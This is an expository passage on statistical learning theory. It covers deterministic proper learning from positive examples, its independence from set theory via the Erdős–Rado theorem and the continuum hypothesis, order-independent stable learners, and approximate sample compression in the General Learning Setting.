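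On a very large set A, every deterministic learner fails. The proof uses the Erdős–Rado theorem, an extension of Ramsey's theorem to infinitely many colours. (According to the paper's disclosure, the AI model GPT-6-Pro suggested using it.)

1. Fix the sample size n. Colour each set of n points from A by the learner's output on it: colour j if the output is h_j, and colour 0 if it is a single point.
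2. If A is large enough, it has an infinite subset F in which all sets of n points have the same colour.
3. Let the positive examples be uniform over N points of F. For n = 100, taking N = 19,800 makes all examples distinct with probability at least 3/4.
4. If the common colour is 0, the learner returns one point and misses almost everything. If it is j, let the true concept be h_{j+1} and put half of the total probability on b_j. The learner then includes b_j, and its error is at least 1/2.

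Ramsey's theorem holds for any infinite set if there are finitely many colours. With infinitely many colours, even a set as large as the real numbers can be too small. For example, we can colour each pair of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s by the first position where they differ. No three sequences then have the same colour for all three pairs, because at least two of them agree at any given position. The required size grows with n, and to cover all n at once, A must be at least as large as ℶ_ω, the limit of the sizes obtained by starting with the natural numbers and repeatedly taking the set of all subsets.

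Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra characterise the classes that have a deterministic proper learner when the domain is smaller than ℵ_ω, the limit of the sizes ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. This covers all countable domains. Such a learner exists exactly when the class has finite VC dimension, has uniform exterior separability and contains, for each point x in some concept, the intersection of all concepts containing x. The last condition handles samples that consist of one point repeated n times, which offer no variation to exploit. The proof uses Bob's strategy to sort the possible samples into finite groups, then chooses outputs within each group so that no point is wrongly included too often.

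From ℶ_ω upwards, the marker class meets the three conditions but is not learnable. The generalised continuum hypothesis states that the set of all subsets of an infinite set always has the next larger size. Under this hypothesis, ℵ_ω equals ℶ_ω and the threshold is exact. Without it, there may be a gap between ℵ_ω and ℶ_ω where no characterisation is known.

The independence proof uses a set A of size exactly ℵ_ω. Under the generalised continuum hypothesis, this class has no deterministic learner. Cohen's method can add enough real numbers to the model to make A smaller than the set of reals, and the rational cuts then provide a learner. The points and hypotheses stay the same, so no dimension of finite character characterises deterministic proper learning from positive examples either.

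### Rules that ignore the order of the sample

Hiding the order matters here because order is a source of randomness. Compare the examples two at a time, using a fixed ordering of the domain. Whenever two examples differ, either one is equally likely to have come first, which amounts to a fair coin flip. A deterministic rule that sees the order can use these flips to choose a marker, so it learns the marker class on every domain. (If nearly all the examples are equal, there are few flips, but the rule can return that one point.)

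Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had asked a similar question about the General Learning Setting, namely whether a learnable problem always has a deterministic, order-independent AERM with uniform replace-one stability. Their rule A′ uses the first √m examples, so it depends on the order, and the rule Ā avoids this only by randomising. They thought that order should not matter, since the examples are independent draws.

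Positive-only learning lies outside the General Learning Setting, so the marker class doesn't settle whether a combinatorial dimension can replace the stability condition. If the sample came from the full distribution, a wrong marker with half of the probability would soon appear in it.

If the question is taken literally, though, the answer is no, as the problem of predicting a random bit shows. A deterministic, order-independent rule can depend only on the number of 1s in the sample. Unless the rule ignores the data, its output changes between some counts c and c + 1. In a sample of size m with c 1s, replacing any one of the m − c 0s with a 1 changes the output. In a sample with c + 1 1s, replacing any one of the c + 1 1s with a 0 changes it. These two counts add up to m + 1, so in at least one of the samples more than half of the single-bit replacements change the output, and the average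 change in loss exceeds 1/2.

With average replace-one stability instead of the uniform version, the answer is yes. The reason is again a connection between learning and compression.

### Compression in the General Learning Setting

Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced sample compression schemes, which keep a few of the training examples and reconstruct a hypothesis from them alone. They showed that compression implies learnability in binary classification. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues credit later work, including a 2016 paper by Ofir David, Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff, with showing the converse, that compression-based algorithms can learn every learnable class.

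In the General Learning Setting, compression has to be approximate, and the equivalence then has a short proof. Suppose A learns a problem with rate ε_cons, and let k = √m. A new rule runs A on every sequence of k examples from the sample, with repeats allowed, and returns the output with the lowest average loss on the whole sample, breaking ties by a fixed ordering of H.

- *The output nearly minimises the empirical risk.* By the resampling argument, A's outputs on random sequences have an average excess empirical risk of at most ε_cons(k), and the best of them is no worse than the average.
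- *The output generalises.* Each candidate depends on at most k examples, so the remaining ones are fresh for it. There are m^k sequences, and Hoeffding's inequality keeps the two risks of all the candidates within about B·√(2k·log(m)/m) of each other. For m = 10⁸ and B = 1, that is 0.06.

This rule is deterministic, ignores the order of the sample and learns the problem. If A is a proper learner, the rule is also an AERM with average replace-one stability.

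The argument also shows that a problem is learnable if and only if there are a reconstruction function, a number k(m) with k(m)·log(m)/m tending to zero, and a rate ε(m) that satisfy the following condition. Every sample of m examples contains k(m) examples, possibly with repeats, from which the function reconstructs a hypothesis whose empirical risk is within ε(m) of the lowest. The proof does not assume that the learner is proper, so the result also holds for improper learners if the reconstructed hypothesis may lie outside H.

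Unlike the stability theorem, this condition involves no probability distribution, only finite samples and their average losses. In that respect it is the kind of combinatorial condition that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked for. But it isn't a dimension of finite character, because checking it requires a search through all reconstruction functions, and for the finite subsets of [0, 1], the existence of a suitable one can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms of set theory.
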